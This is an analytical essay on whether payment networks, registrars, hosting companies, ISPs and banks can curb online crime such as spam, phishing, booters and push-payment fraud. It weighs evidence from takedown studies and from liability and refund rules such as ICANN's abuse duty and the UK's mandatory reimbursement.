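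Governments can also cut an exchange off from ordinary banks. In 2024, FinCEN prohibited US financial institutions from transferring funds to or from PM2BTC, an exchange with ties to Russia that had handled ransomware payments, according to RegAlert's *Imposition of Special Measure Prohibiting the Transmittal of Funds Involving PM2BTC* (2024). FinCEN issued a similar order against MEXC, a much larger exchange, on November 6, 2026. The Treasury linked at least $16 billion in MEXC transactions over five years to cybercrime and sanctions evasion, according to *FinCEN Ordered U.S. Financial Institutions to Cut Off MEXC Global* (2026).

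MEXC was processing over $1 billion a day in September, so $16 billion is about 16 days' business. Most of those the order affects may have had nothing to do with crime. The $16 billion also doesn't establish that MEXC is a chokepoint, because it isn't a share of all ransomware or fraud payments. The Treasury also found that MEXC had dealt with Garantex, a Russian exchange already under sanctions, and with its successor, Grinex, as recently as June 2026.

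The order takes effect 30 days after its publication on November 10, so its full results will take time to appear. It doesn't freeze customers' accounts, but *MEXC Is Being Cut Off From US Banks* (Stone, 2026) reports that other exchanges were already delaying or refusing transfers from MEXC. If that continues, the order could restrict MEXC's business well beyond the United States.

### Customers and victims

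Payment pressure worked best against people who were selling something to willing buyers. Someone who wants cheap software is unlikely to learn how to use Bitcoin if another shop takes Visa. A ransomware victim has no other seller to turn to, and the target of an investment fraud believes that buying cryptocurrency is the purpose of the transaction. In both cases, the criminal can insist on a method of payment that would have ruined an online pharmacy by driving away its customers.

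The card networks also had contracts with every bank involved. Visa could threaten to fine a bank in Azerbaijan or Mauritius without going to a local court, and the bank would lose far more by leaving the network than by dropping a few pharmacies. No company has such power over all exchanges and stablecoins, though Tether comes closest as long as criminals prefer its token.

Most victims of investment fraud, however, start with money in an ordinary bank account. They usually have to pay an exchange before they can send cryptocurrency, and their bank can still question or stop that payment. Banks have more reason to do so in countries where they must refund fraud victims.

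## Can registrars and hosting companies stop abuse, or does it move?

Criminals who avoid card payments still need a website and a domain name that leads victims to it. Registrars and hosting companies can take these away within minutes, but the criminals can often replace them just as fast.

### Who can switch off what?

A registrar can suspend any name it has sold and lock it so that the customer can't move it to another registrar. A registry can suspend any name under its ending, whichever registrar sold it. It can also redirect the name to its own server or delete it.

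A registrar cannot remove a single page from a website. It can suspend the domain name, but that also cuts off every other page and email address that uses the name, which matters when a criminal has hacked an honest company's website. The rules on this come from the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit organisation that accredits registrars to sell .com and other generic endings. ICANN's *Advisory* on abuse gives two invented examples. In one, a five-day-old name leads only to a fake bank login page, and the registrar suspends it. In the other, someone has put a phishing page on the site of one branch of a car dealership. Suspending the name would disconnect all the branches and the company's email, so the registrar asks the company to remove the page.

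A hosting company can delete an abusive page and leave the rest of the site alone, or switch off a whole server. If it ignores complaints, the larger networks that connect it to the internet can disconnect it, but that also takes its honest customers offline.

In 2010, spammers could already replace a lost domain within minutes, and many abusers also keep spare names. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) examined 1.36 million domains that attackers seemed to have registered themselves. The domains first appeared on VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of many security products, between January and May 2026. About 30% appeared there within a week of registration, but the median delay was 60 days. Some of that delay may be due to slow detection, but it also fits with attackers buying names before they need them.

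### From Chinese names to Russian ones

For much of 2007 and 2008, anyone could register a .cn domain for one yuan, about 15 US cents, with little paperwork, and spammers bought them in large numbers. In December 2009, the Chinese registry began requiring paper documents and restricted registrations by individuals. The lowest price rose to about $10.

In *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (2011), Liu, Levchenko and colleagues used spam collections and registration records to track what spammers did next. Spammers almost stopped registering .cn names within days. By mid-January, they were registering as many .ru names as they had .cn names before the change. They kept using their old .cn names in spam for about six weeks, probably until they ran out, then switched to .ru within a week. The total volume of spam did not change.

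The study's second case was eNom, a registrar that critics had accused of ignoring complaints about illegal pharmacies. In September 2010, eNom agreed to act on reports from LegitScript, a company that checks online pharmacies. Liu and colleagues had already listed 14,286 .com domains that led from spam to pharmacies, including 1,223 registered with eNom. By late January, eNom had suspended 825 of its domains on the list, or 67%. Another 151 had moved to other registrars, including 100 that RX-Promotion transferred to the registrar Realtime over three days in October.

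The spammers probably lost little from the suspensions, although Liu and colleagues regard the suspended names as real losses. Most of the suspensions came on December 22, more than seven weeks after the researchers had finished collecting the spam, and earlier research on the Storm botnet had found that spammers advertised a domain for less than six days on average. The spammers had presumably finished using many of the names by then. And 47% of the pharmacy domains at other registrars had also disappeared before they were due to expire, so eNom's actions can't account for all of its 67%.

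Even perfect enforcement at eNom would have reached only 9% of the pharmacy domains. Liu and colleagues concluded that local action was likely to be ineffective and that stricter rules would have to apply worldwide, through ICANN. A global price rise could have hurt even RX-Promotion, which spent only 1.5% of its revenue on domains. At ten times the price, buying the same number would have taken another 13.5% of revenue, most of its profit of about 16%. It would probably have bought fewer domains and used each for longer, which would have given blacklists more time to work. Honest customers would also have paid the higher price.

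### What attracts abusers to a registrar?

If spammers choose names by price, registrars might deter them without suspending any domains. Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025), in *INFERMAL*, tested price and other explanations in a project that ICANN coordinated. They started with 534,000 phishing links from August 2023 to January 2024 and removed those on hacked websites and free services. They kept only domains that were less than 90 days old when blocklisted and that a registrar or registry later took down. This left 14,474 domains from 31 registrars whose prices and services they could look up for the day of registration.

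Nearly half of these names cost $2 or less. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) gives an average price of $4.71 for phishing domains and $8.62 for legitimate ones.

The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how the number of phishing domains varied across 1,066 combinations of registrar and domain ending, such as .top names from NameSilo. They used a second model to compare individual phishing domains with about 15,400 legitimate ones.

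| Feature | Number of phishing domains (first model) | Odds that a domain is malicious (second model) |
|---|---|---|
| Each $1 of discount | 49% higher | 1.3% higher |
| Each $1 off the normal price | About 7% higher | No clear difference |
| Restrictions on who can register | 63% lower | 19% lower |
| Cryptocurrency accepted | 30% higher | No clear difference |

In the first model, letting customers create accounts or register names automatically through software was also associated with a fivefold increase in phishing domains. Checking a customer's email address or phone number before the purchase was associated with 70% fewer phishing domains.

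People usually quote these large effects, but the first model doesn't account for the size of a registrar's business. A popular registrar sells more names to phishers and to everyone else, and it may also be more likely to offer discounts and automated purchases. The model also links free security certificates to 81% fewer phishing domains, although a free certificate should make a phisher's work easier. The second model is a better guide to what attracts phishers in particular, and its effects are much smaller. In that model, the odds that a domain is malicious are about 14% higher with a $10 discount.

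Restrictions reduced abuse in both models, which matches what happened to .cn. But .cn also shows the limit of this evidence. Phishers who avoid a strict registrar today can go to a lenient one, and neither model can predict what they would do if all registrars were strict. Nosyk and colleagues suggest phishers might use stolen identities or hack more legitimate websites.

### A few registrars with most of the abuse

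Four registrars (GNAME, Dynadot, NameSilo and Namecheap) sold 36% of the attackers' domains that Mashood and Nabeel studied in 2026, and the ten largest sources sold 59%. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026) used a different method and found a higher concentration. Of nearly 85 million generic domains registered in 2025, 8.5 million were on blocklists by mid-May 2026, and five registrars accounted for half of those.

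At some registrars and registries, more than half of all new names ended up on blocklists, and at a few the share was as high as 80%. Others grew without attracting unusual levels of abuse, so size alone can't explain this pattern.

Interisle, a consulting firm, estimates that criminals bought as many as 16.8 million domains in 2025, or 20% of the total. The estimate includes domains already on blocklists, domains expected to be listed later, and domains that seem to belong to the same buyers. On an ICANN mailing list, karl (2026) objected that even the 10% figure for blocklisted domains is a form of hearsay, since a blocklist entry is a third party's opinion and not direct evidence. The objection is reasonable for any single domain, and an owner who faces suspension should be able to raise it. It matters less for the overall pattern, unless blocklists are biased against the same few registrars.

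Mashood and Nabeel recommend limits on bulk registration because 78% of the attackers' domains belonged to a batch, which they defined as at least five malicious domains from one registrar on one day. But GNAME sold more than 147,000 of the domains in the study, or about 400 a day if the sales were spread over a year, so nearly all of its names would count even if every buyer acted alone. The largest batches are better evidence of bulk registration. NameSilo sold 2,168 malicious names on one day in February, and many names in such batches look computer-generated, such as 10jfr.top and 10jgr.top.

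A handful of companies could therefore greatly reduce the number of malicious domains they sell. But the study found 4,464 other registrars in the records, so closing the popular ones to abusers would not by itself create a chokepoint.

### What ICANN's contracts require

Since April 5, 2024, ICANN's contracts have required all registrars and registries that deal in generic domain endings to act against DNS (domain name system) abuse. The term covers phishing, malware, botnets, pharming (secretly redirecting people to fraudulent sites) and spam that delivers any of these. A registrar with "actionable evidence" that someone is using a name for DNS abuse must promptly take reasonable steps to stop or disrupt it. A registry must at least pass the evidence to the registrar or act itself.

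This is close to the worldwide rule that Liu and colleagues wanted, but it has large gaps. ICANN's contracts don't cover country endings such as .ru and .cn. Spam that only advertises counterfeit pills doesn't count as DNS abuse, so the duty would not have covered most of the pharmacy domains at eNom. The contracts also set no deadline, and in ICANN's examples, two or three business days counts as prompt.

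ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026) reports 463 investigations under the new duty in its first 20 months. Only four led to a formal notice of breach, the stage at which ICANN publicly names the company. Most companies corrected the problem before then. NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026), a registrar's account, reports nearly 530 investigations after two years, which contributed directly to action against more than 25,000 domains.

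That is about 0.3% of the 8.5 million blocklisted domains registered in 2025 alone. ICANN argues that the main benefit comes from making companies change their procedures. Its best example is a registry that introduced new systems after a notice of breach and then dealt with over 450,000 malicious domains within a few months. If that is typical of what a serious investigation can do, four notices in 20 months is very few.

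Complaints from outsiders are a poor way to find such companies. ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Metrics July 2025 to June 2026* (2026) shows that staff closed 97% of abuse complaints as invalid, or 95% if one month with 6,000 invalid complaints is excluded. ICANN checks only whether a complaint falls within its contracts, so a complaint about a harmful website can still be invalid. Some people complained to ICANN on the same day they reported the domain, before the registrar had time to act.

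ICANN has begun to look for problems itself. Its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026), which staff presented in April, is meant to identify companies that complaints and audits miss. In August, ICANN consulted on whether a registrar that finds one abusive domain should have to check for others connected to it, according to CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals* (2026). Such a rule would make buying domains in bulk riskier, because a phisher with 200 names in one account could lose all of them after a single report. To avoid that, the phisher would have to divide them among several accounts.

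### How fast is fast enough?

A phishing site can collect passwords as soon as the first emails arrive, so how long it stays online matters more than whether it is eventually removed. Moore and Clayton measured this in 2007 in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, when banks were already pressing hosts to remove fake login pages. Half of the ordinary phishing sites were gone within about 20 hours, but the average lifetime was around 60 hours because a minority lasted much longer. They concluded that removal helped against phishing but was too slow to prevent all the losses.

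Much of the delay occurred because the companies that banks hire to get phishing sites removed didn't cooperate. These companies compete with each other, and according to Light Blue Touchpaper (2009), the blog of Cambridge's security researchers, they refused to share their lists of sites. When a bank's company didn't know about a site that others had found, the site lasted about five days longer, as CircleID (2008) reported from a later paper by Moore and Clayton. If the company learned of it late, the delay was about two days. Someone could have saved that time by sending registrars and hosts the existing lists, without having to persuade them of anything new.

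The most organised phishers of the period, known as the rock-phish gang, registered their own domains and pointed them to hacked computers that relayed visitors to a hidden server. Some domains used several relays at once, so removing one relay achieved little, but suspending the domain cut off all of them. *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, Moore's slides on the research, reports a correlation of only 0.142 between the number of domains and the number of relays that defenders removed each day. Registrars and hosts seem to have been working separately against the same gang.

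More recent figures appear to conflict. Nosyk and colleagues found that phishing domains stayed up for only about an hour after they appeared on a blocklist. The researchers' own reports made no difference, since 768 domains that they reported lasted 70 minutes on average and the others 61. Registrars were perhaps already watching the blocklists. But the DNS Research Federation's *DNS Abuse Mitigation Report* found much slower action on phishing and malware. Registrars and registries acted within 24 hours in 13% of cases in September 2024 and 20% in early 2025, and the share they acted on within seven days reached 55%.

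The first study probably overstates how quickly registrars act, because it left out every domain that nobody took down within a month. The second may include hacked websites, which a registrar often shouldn't suspend. The rise from 13% to 20% followed the new ICANN duty, but without a comparison group, it's unclear whether the duty caused the rise.

Nosyk and colleagues found almost no relationship between how quickly a registrar acted and how many phishers used it. One explanation is that even an hour is long enough for a phisher to make a profit. If a domain costs $2 and a single stolen password is worth more than that, faster suspension protects some victims but doesn't make phishing unprofitable.

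### McColo, November 2008

McColo, a hosting company in California, housed the control servers for six major botnets. The larger networks that connected McColo to the internet cut it off on November 11, 2008, after receiving evidence of what was on its network.

When McColo was shut down, infected computers around the world lost contact with their controllers, and spam fell at once. Reported declines ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%, and thought the lowest figures came from companies that counted only the spam that got past their filters. In *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, Clayton checked the mail that reached a British ISP and confirmed the drop, but found that the spam that disappeared was disproportionately the kind that simple filters already caught. The spam reaching people's inboxes therefore probably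 fell by less than the total.

The computers remained infected, and their operators only had to regain control of them. When McColo got back online for a few hours through another network, Telia, the machines resumed sending spam. The operators of the Mega-D botnet set up new control servers in about three weeks, according to eWeek's *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback*, and Mega-D was soon sending up to 48% of the spam that one security company received. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) reports that total spam began to rise after two weeks and took four months to return to its old level.

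If spam fell by 60% and then rose steadily to its earlier level over four months, disconnecting McColo prevented about 36 days' worth of spam. That is a good result for a decision by a few network companies, but it was hard to repeat because the spammers learned from it. Five months later, eWeek reported that Google's security team thought spammers were adopting new strategies to avoid another McColo.

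### Bulletproof hosts after McColo

The six botnets' controllers were easy to disconnect because they were in one building. MaxiDed, a later bulletproof host, was much more spread out. Dutch police seized its servers in 2018, and Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues analysed the records in *Platforms in Everything* (2019). MaxiDed had become a marketplace where outside merchants offered servers they rented from hundreds of ordinary hosting companies. If one of those companies noticed the abuse and closed a server, the customer could move to another.

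The researchers found few chokepoints among MaxiDed's suppliers, but its profit margins were so thin that even a small rise in costs might have made the business unsustainable. The online pharmacies were in almost the opposite position, since they earned enough to survive higher costs but had few banks to choose from. The cost of replacing servers and refunding customers can use up a bulletproof host's profit even if some of its servers are never found.

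Governments have since tried sanctions, which bar companies in their countries from doing business with the host. The United States sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian bulletproof host, in July 2025. In November, the US Treasury added Hypercore, a British company that it said Aeza had been using since the first sanctions to hide its connection to its network. The European Union sanctioned another host, Stark Industries, in May 2025. In September, KrebsOnSecurity reported that the business had continued under a new name and that its network had moved to a Dutch company.

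Renaming a hosting company costs little, and in both cases it happened quickly. Sanctions may still raise a host's costs, because it needs suppliers who will rent it internet addresses and connect it to other networks, and it has to win their trust again under each new name. Without records like MaxiDed's, it is hard to tell whether that is enough to make a host unprofitable.

Ordinary companies also carry a lot of abuse. Mashood and Nabeel found that eight of the ten internet addresses behind the most malicious domains belonged to Cloudflare, and that 43% of the attackers' domains used its network at some point. Cloudflare mostly relays traffic between websites and their visitors, which protects the sites from attack and hides where their servers are. It can stop relaying traffic to a site, but the site remains on its own host and can look for another company to protect it.

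### Kiwi Farms loses its protection

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members collect information about people and harass them. After a public campaign by some of its targets, Cloudflare stopped protecting it in September 2022, and other infrastructure companies also refused to serve it over the following months. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson studied the results in *No Easy Way Out* (2024) and described the companies' actions as probably the industry's most extensive effort of this kind.

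The forum was online only intermittently for several weeks. Some of its members moved to Telegram, and its traffic spread across domains it had previously abandoned. Then the people leading the campaign lost interest, the main domain came back, and users returned to it. Afterwards, the forum had about half as many active users, posts and visits as before.

Halving activity on the harassment forum Kiwi Farms was a substantial effect, although the campaign had aimed to close it. The firms had to keep refusing service, and new firms had to join them each time the forum found another provider, while its operator needed only one provider to accept it. He also had a stronger reason to persist than the companies, for which the forum was a minor customer and a source of bad publicity. Some people objected in principle to infrastructure firms deciding which lawful speech stays online.

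Vu, Hutchings and Anderson doubt that court orders against one provider after another would do better if the authorities can't arrest or otherwise deter the people who maintain the site.

### Police and the booters

The best measurements of displacement come from studies of booters, websites that charge a few tens of dollars a month to flood a chosen target with junk traffic. Researchers can count the attacks worldwide, so they can see whether closing some booters reduces the total or just moves customers to the others.

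*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) examines how five years of police action against booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, affected the number of attacks. Closing a single booter led to a significant but short drop. Two wider interventions had longer effects. In 2016, HackForums closed the section of its forum where many booters advertised, and attacks fell for 13 weeks. In December 2018, the FBI seized several booters and made arrests. Attacks fell by a third for at least ten weeks, and the structure of the market changed permanently.

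HackForums had brought customers to the booters but had not run or hosted them. Its decision affected all the sellers at once, whereas each seller could easily have replaced a server or a domain.

Police seized many more booter domains in December 2022 and again in May 2023. Vu, Collier and colleagues assessed both waves in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025):

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
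| Seized booters that returned | Over half | All |
| Median time to return | One day | Two days |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | 20 to 40% fewer, for about six weeks at most | Little or none |

The seizures kept booters offline only briefly, but the booters that came back, often under nearly identical names, had 80 to 90% fewer visitors than before. Their old customers didn't know the new address, had found another booter, or no longer trusted the site. A booter could replace its domain in a day, but rebuilding its customer base took far longer. The formula in the first section counts only time offline, so it puts the loss at about 2% of business for a booter that loses its domain every 90 days and needs two days to return.

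This explains how the seizures could badly damage individual booters but affect the total number of attacks only briefly. Customers who didn't follow their old booter could go to one the police had missed. It may also explain why a second wave of seizures did little to the booters, whereas Microsoft's repeated complaints had closed most of the programs selling counterfeit software and left customers few other sellers.

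Repetition also made booter users more worried about their safety, as their online discussions showed, and led some operators to leave the business. Attack counts don't measure these effects. Many users are young and may not realise that buying an attack is a crime. From late 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements to tell people looking for booters that it is. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while those on American targets continued to rise.

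## Should intermediaries be made responsible, and by what means?

Cloudflare and the networks that disconnected McColo chose to act, while banks dropped online pharmacies because they had little choice under Visa's rules. A government could go further and make intermediaries pay for abuse they fail to stop. Lawyers debated this in the early 2000s, when worms and viruses were spreading through home computers and American law was moving towards protecting ISPs from lawsuits.

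### The case for liability

Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, argued that ISPs should bear some of the cost when their customers spread malicious software. They took no position on whether an ISP should pay in every such case (strict liability) or only if it had been careless (negligence).

Lichtman and Posner start from the fact that the law can rarely reach the people who write malicious software. These people are hard to trace, and few could pay for the damage, which some estimates put in the billions of dollars. Lichtman and Posner concede that the owners of infected computers are easy to find and could probably afford their small share of the damage, but suing them one by one could cost more than it recovered.

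Private agreements hadn't solved the problem either. ISPs already had contracts with each other to exchange traffic, so they could have agreed to pay for damage their customers did on other networks. Lichtman and Posner suggest that such terms would have gone out of date too quickly and that too many companies would have had to approve each change.

*Internet Security without Law*, a paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, reaches the opposite conclusion. It notes that ISPs have spent a lot on reducing malware without formal liability. According to the Mercatus Center's summary, networks can disconnect a careless ISP promptly, while standards set by courts adapt slowly. The disconnection of McColo, which no court ordered, supports this view. But the threat of disconnection is much weaker against the largest ISPs, which are too big to cut off.

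The argument also works only if ISPs can do something about the harm. Lichtman and Posner, who admitted they weren't experts on the technology, imagined an ISP noticing unusual traffic, phoning the customer and slowing the connection if necessary. Later quarantine trials confirmed that ISPs can help.

An intermediary's ability to prevent harm isn't enough to justify making it liable. Lichtman and Posner give the example of a telephone company that could deter prank calls by monitoring everyone's calling patterns. The loss of privacy and the interference with ordinary calls would probably be worse than the pranks.

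### But the ISP didn't infect anyone

Van Eeten told the Dutch magazine Computable that ISPs neither own the infected machines nor cause the infections, so there are limits to what anyone can ask of ISPs. He also thought it would be senseless to ask nothing of them, and said the ISPs agreed.

Lichtman and Posner reply that the law often makes one party pay for another's wrongdoing. An employer may have to pay for an accident that a delivery driver causes, and a landlord who takes too few precautions may be liable for crimes against tenants. An ISP is more like the landlord, because an employer chooses its drivers and directs their work, whereas an ISP has little say in what its customers do. The landlord comparison supports making an ISP pay if it ignores an infection it knows about, but is weaker support for making it pay for every infection.

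In a 2003 case about websites that sold illegal videotapes, the American judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that landlords, phone companies and web hosts could all find out what a customer was doing, at some cost, but that the law didn't require them to do so to protect strangers. Lichtman and Posner accepted the result, because a host can't easily distinguish an illegal tape from a lawful one. But they thought his reasoning went too far, since a delivery company might be liable for carrying a parcel that obviously contained a bomb.

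### What would make an ISP act?

An ISP may do nothing even when acting would benefit society. Suppose, for illustration, that contacting an infected customer costs 10 and raises the chance of cleanup by 25 percentage points. The ISP then spends 40 for each additional infection it removes, so contacting customers is worthwhile for society if an infection does more than 40 of harm.

Suppose an infection causes $100 of harm. Contacting an infected customer costs the ISP $10 and prevents $25 of that harm on average. But if the ISP bears only $5 of the $100, perhaps through support calls and blocked mail, each contact saves it only $1.25, so it loses $8.75.

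A government can change this calculation in several ways:

| Measure | When the ISP would contact the customer |
|---|---|
| Voluntary code or published ranking | If ignoring the customer does more than 8.75 of damage to its reputation |
| Subsidy, such as a public support centre | If the subsidy covers more than 8.75 of the cost |
| Fine for not contacting the customer | If the fine is more than 8.75 |
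| Fine for any infection that remains | If the fine is more than 35 |
| Liability for the harm to others | If victims recover more than 35 of the 95 they lose |
| Immunity for ISPs that contact customers | If lawsuits would otherwise cost it more than 8.75 per infection |

If an ISP is fined for an infection that remains, the fine has to be higher than one for failing to contact the customer, because contact reduces the ISP's chance of being fined by only 25 percentage points. Contact reduces the chance of liability by the same amount, so if victims recover only a third of their losses because most never sue, the ISP still won't act.

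Liability has the advantage of adjusting to the harm. If an infection does only 30 of harm, a contact prevents 7.5 of it and isn't worth 10. An ISP liable for all the harm would rightly leave that customer alone, but a fine of 9 for not making contact would still force it to act. To set a sensible fine, a government needs a good estimate of the harm a typical infection does.

### Who would sue, and who would pay?

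Courts would need the same information for each case. A worm that slows the internet slightly may cost each victim too little to justify a lawsuit, and may have passed through many networks. Lichtman and Posner suggest class actions or lawsuits by the government. They would also let a victim claim the whole loss from any one of the responsible ISPs, which could then try to recover some of it from the others. This might work for a single large attack, but is unlikely to work for the small losses that one infected computer causes to thousands of strangers.

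An ISP might also protect itself by keeping fewer records, which would make infections harder to trace. To discourage this, Lichtman and Posner would require the ISP to prove that it had taken adequate precautions.

Customers would probably pay for much of this through higher prices. In the example, if 5% of customers are infected, contacting them all once costs 0.50 per customer, which seems modest. But building a system can be a heavy financial burden for a small company. If an automated quarantine system costs 1 million, that is 0.25 per customer at an ISP with four million customers and 50 per customer at an ISP with 20,000.

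ISPs might also respond to liability by dropping risky customers. Hamdani, in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (2002), argued that they would drop too many, because an ISP doesn't receive the full value of what its customers do online. Lichtman and Posner answer that restaurants also benefit their neighbours, and that cities attract them with tax breaks instead of excusing them from health inspections. Governments could likewise subsidise internet access. A subsidy would help people who can't afford a higher price, but not a household that loses its connection because of a false report.

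Finally, strict rules in one country might only move the abuse to another. Lichtman and Posner hoped that countries with good rules would refuse traffic from countries without them, which would have partly broken up the internet. This objection is weaker for infected home computers than for hosting, but attackers can still infect new machines on a less careful ISP's network.

### A fixed charge for slow ISPs

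In a 2008 report for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, Anderson, Böhme, Clayton and Moore also concluded that ISPs were best placed to deal with infected home computers. They thought self-regulation had failed. In a survey of ISPs by the security company Arbor Networks, 41% said they should clean up infected machines, 30% said they shouldn't and the rest were unsure.

They considered a tax on harmful traffic, but saw no easy way to set the rate. They also considered letting ISPs buy and sell permits for such traffic, as power companies do for carbon. That would have helped small ISPs, which could buy permits from larger ones instead of building their own filters. But spam was the only harmful traffic anyone could measure consistently, and an ISP couldn't predict how much spam its customers would send.

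Lawsuits would be expensive, and victims would struggle to put a value on their losses. The report therefore recommended a fixed charge for ISPs that let a machine keep causing trouble for more than a set time, such as three hours, after someone reported it. The money would go to the first person to report the machine, or perhaps the first ten, so that a computer sending millions of spam messages wouldn't lead to millions of claims. EU law already gives airline passengers fixed compensation for long delays, regardless of what each passenger lost.

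The proposed three-hour limit would in practice have required ISPs to disconnect infected customers. In the Mirai trial, the typical infection lasted 74 hours among customers who received only an email, so an ISP could rarely have met the limit without cutting the customer off.

To address some of the resulting problems, the ENISA report proposed making people who reported machines responsible for the accuracy of their reports. Customers could insist on reconnection if they accepted full liability, and consumers' contracts would cap the charge the ISP passed on to them at perhaps €50. The report acknowledged that this was its most controversial recommendation. The EU did not adopt it, so there are no results to judge it by.

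### Voluntary codes

Governments mostly asked ISPs to cooperate. In the Dutch covenant of August 2009, fourteen ISPs promised to share information about infected computers. Van Eeten told Computable that the text contained only a few fairly general sentences, and that the government wanted to know what the ISPs were actually doing.

Australia's largest ISPs prepared a code under government pressure, later known as the iCode. According to van Eeten and colleagues, it included contacting infected customers and filtering their connections. Such a code makes it slightly more embarrassing for an ISP to do nothing. Germany made it cheaper for ISPs to act by paying for a call centre to which they could send customers who needed help. Neither measure seems to have been enough to make ISPs contact most infected customers, and the national programmes had no visible effect on Conficker.

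British banking provides better evidence of what a voluntary code can achieve. Its code covered authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer, for example by posing as a seller or a romantic partner. Banks had often refused to refund these payments because the customer had approved them. From 2019, banks that signed the code promised to refund victims unless an exception applied, such as when the victim had ignored a clear warning.

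The code covered around 90% of relevant payments by 2022, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026). In 2023, banks that had signed refunded 68% of the money their customers lost, compared with 17% at banks that hadn't. The 17% excludes TSB, which hadn't signed because it had its own refund guarantee. Including TSB raises the figure to 48%, which makes the code look less effective. Banks that were willing to refund customers were also more likely to sign, so some of the difference between 68% and 48% would probably have existed without the code.

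Customers of the other banks had no such protection, and the banks that had signed the code applied it differently. Parliament therefore required the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees British payment systems, to make refunds compulsory.

### Published rankings

The regulator had also begun publishing figures for individual banks in October 2023. In the first ranking, TSB had fully refunded 94% of the cases reported to it, the highest share of any bank, according to FF News. Later editions also showed how much money each firm's customers sent to fraudsters and how much money from fraud arrived in accounts at each firm.

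Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) found that the rankings had little influence. Most payment firms didn't mention them until the interviewers did, and the general view was that customers ignored them. Some firms said the figures had come up in discussions among senior managers or had put pressure on smaller companies.

Rankings would probably do even less to change ISPs' behaviour. A bank's customers have a selfish reason to care about refunds, whereas a high infection rate at an ISP mainly harms other people. The ENISA report was more hopeful, noting that car thefts in Britain fell considerably after the government began publishing which models were stolen most. But it also described how German insurers had pressed manufacturers to fit electronic locks, which suggests that financial pressure mattered more.

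### Britain makes banks refund fraud victims

Since October 7, 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the firm that received the money normally pay half each. The rule covers transfers between British accounts through Faster Payments, which handles most everyday transfers, and CHAPS, which mainly handles large ones. Unless the customer is vulnerable, firms can deduct up to £100 from a refund, or refuse one if the customer was careless enough.

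The rule made a bigger difference to the firms that received the money. Criminals collect it in "mule" accounts, which often belong to people who let others use them. Before the rule, a firm with many mule accounts lost little when another bank's customer sent money to one of them. One firm told Frontier Economics that without the rule it would not have made major changes to deal with mules while also working on another large project.

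Frontier Economics compared fraud at 20 firms before and after the rule:

| | April to December 2023 | October 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |
| Fraudulent payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |

Total losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The number of payments rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly because of smaller frauds such as fake sales.

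The rule applied to the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group. Frontier Economics points out that fraud fell most at the firms where it had been most common, and treats this as evidence that the rule caused the fall. These firms had the most to gain from better controls, but unusually high rates tend to fall anyway, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it seems. The interviews are more persuasive, because several firms explained what they had changed and said the cost of refunds was the reason.

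The share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%, including frauds the rule doesn't cover. Because losses fell, the total cost of refunds hardly changed. But firms spent roughly £44 million to £56 million more a year on preventing fraud and handling claims. Subtracting this from the £73 million leaves a benefit of £17 million to £29 million, not counting the distress potential victims avoided.

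That benefit could disappear if the rule shifted losses to other kinds of payment. Losses from payments to foreign accounts, which the rule doesn't cover, have grown by £39 million a year since 2023. If the rule caused all of that growth, the net reduction in losses would be £34 million, which is less than the firms' extra costs. Some of the growth would probably have happened anyway, but nobody knows how much.

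UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, disputes that fraud is falling and reports that authorised push payment fraud rose by 19% in 2025. UK Finance includes international and business payments that the refund rule doesn't cover, and it counts a fraud when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays.

Frontier Economics' method is better for judging a rule with a fixed starting date, since claims closed in 2025 can involve payments made before the rule took effect. But to compare like with like, it counted only losses claimed within six months, so it misses many investment and romance frauds, which can last for years and which UK Finance says are growing fast. Both could be right if quick frauds have declined while slow ones have increased.

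### Careless customers and small firms

Lichtman and Posner considered the objection that people will take fewer precautions if someone else pays for their mistakes. The British refund rule provides a test. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms refunded 88% of the money lost in eligible cases in the first 18 months. They rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had been careless, and the regulator saw no sign that people had become significantly less cautious.

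The 3% figure is a poor measure of caution, however. According to Frontier Economics, one firm rejected more than a quarter of claims for this reason and others rejected none, so the figure depends heavily on each firm's policy. The fall in fraud is better evidence, since a large increase in carelessness should have led to more fraud. People also still have a reason to be careful, because being defrauded is unpleasant even with a refund.

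The costs were uneven, as critics of liability would expect. For most firms, annual refunds fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue. Three firms had larger increases, including one of 2.6%. The evaluation found no sign of more firms leaving the market or fewer entering it. But it covered only the first year, and some interviewees feared that liability would discourage new firms and lead existing ones to drop riskier customers.

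### Should phone companies and platforms pay too?

UK Finance complains that only banks refund victims, although most frauds begin online or by phone. The banks have an interest in sharing the cost, but their complaint fits the economic argument for liability. If a social media company can remove a fake advertisement more cheaply than a bank can stop each payment that results from it, the company should have an incentive to remove it.

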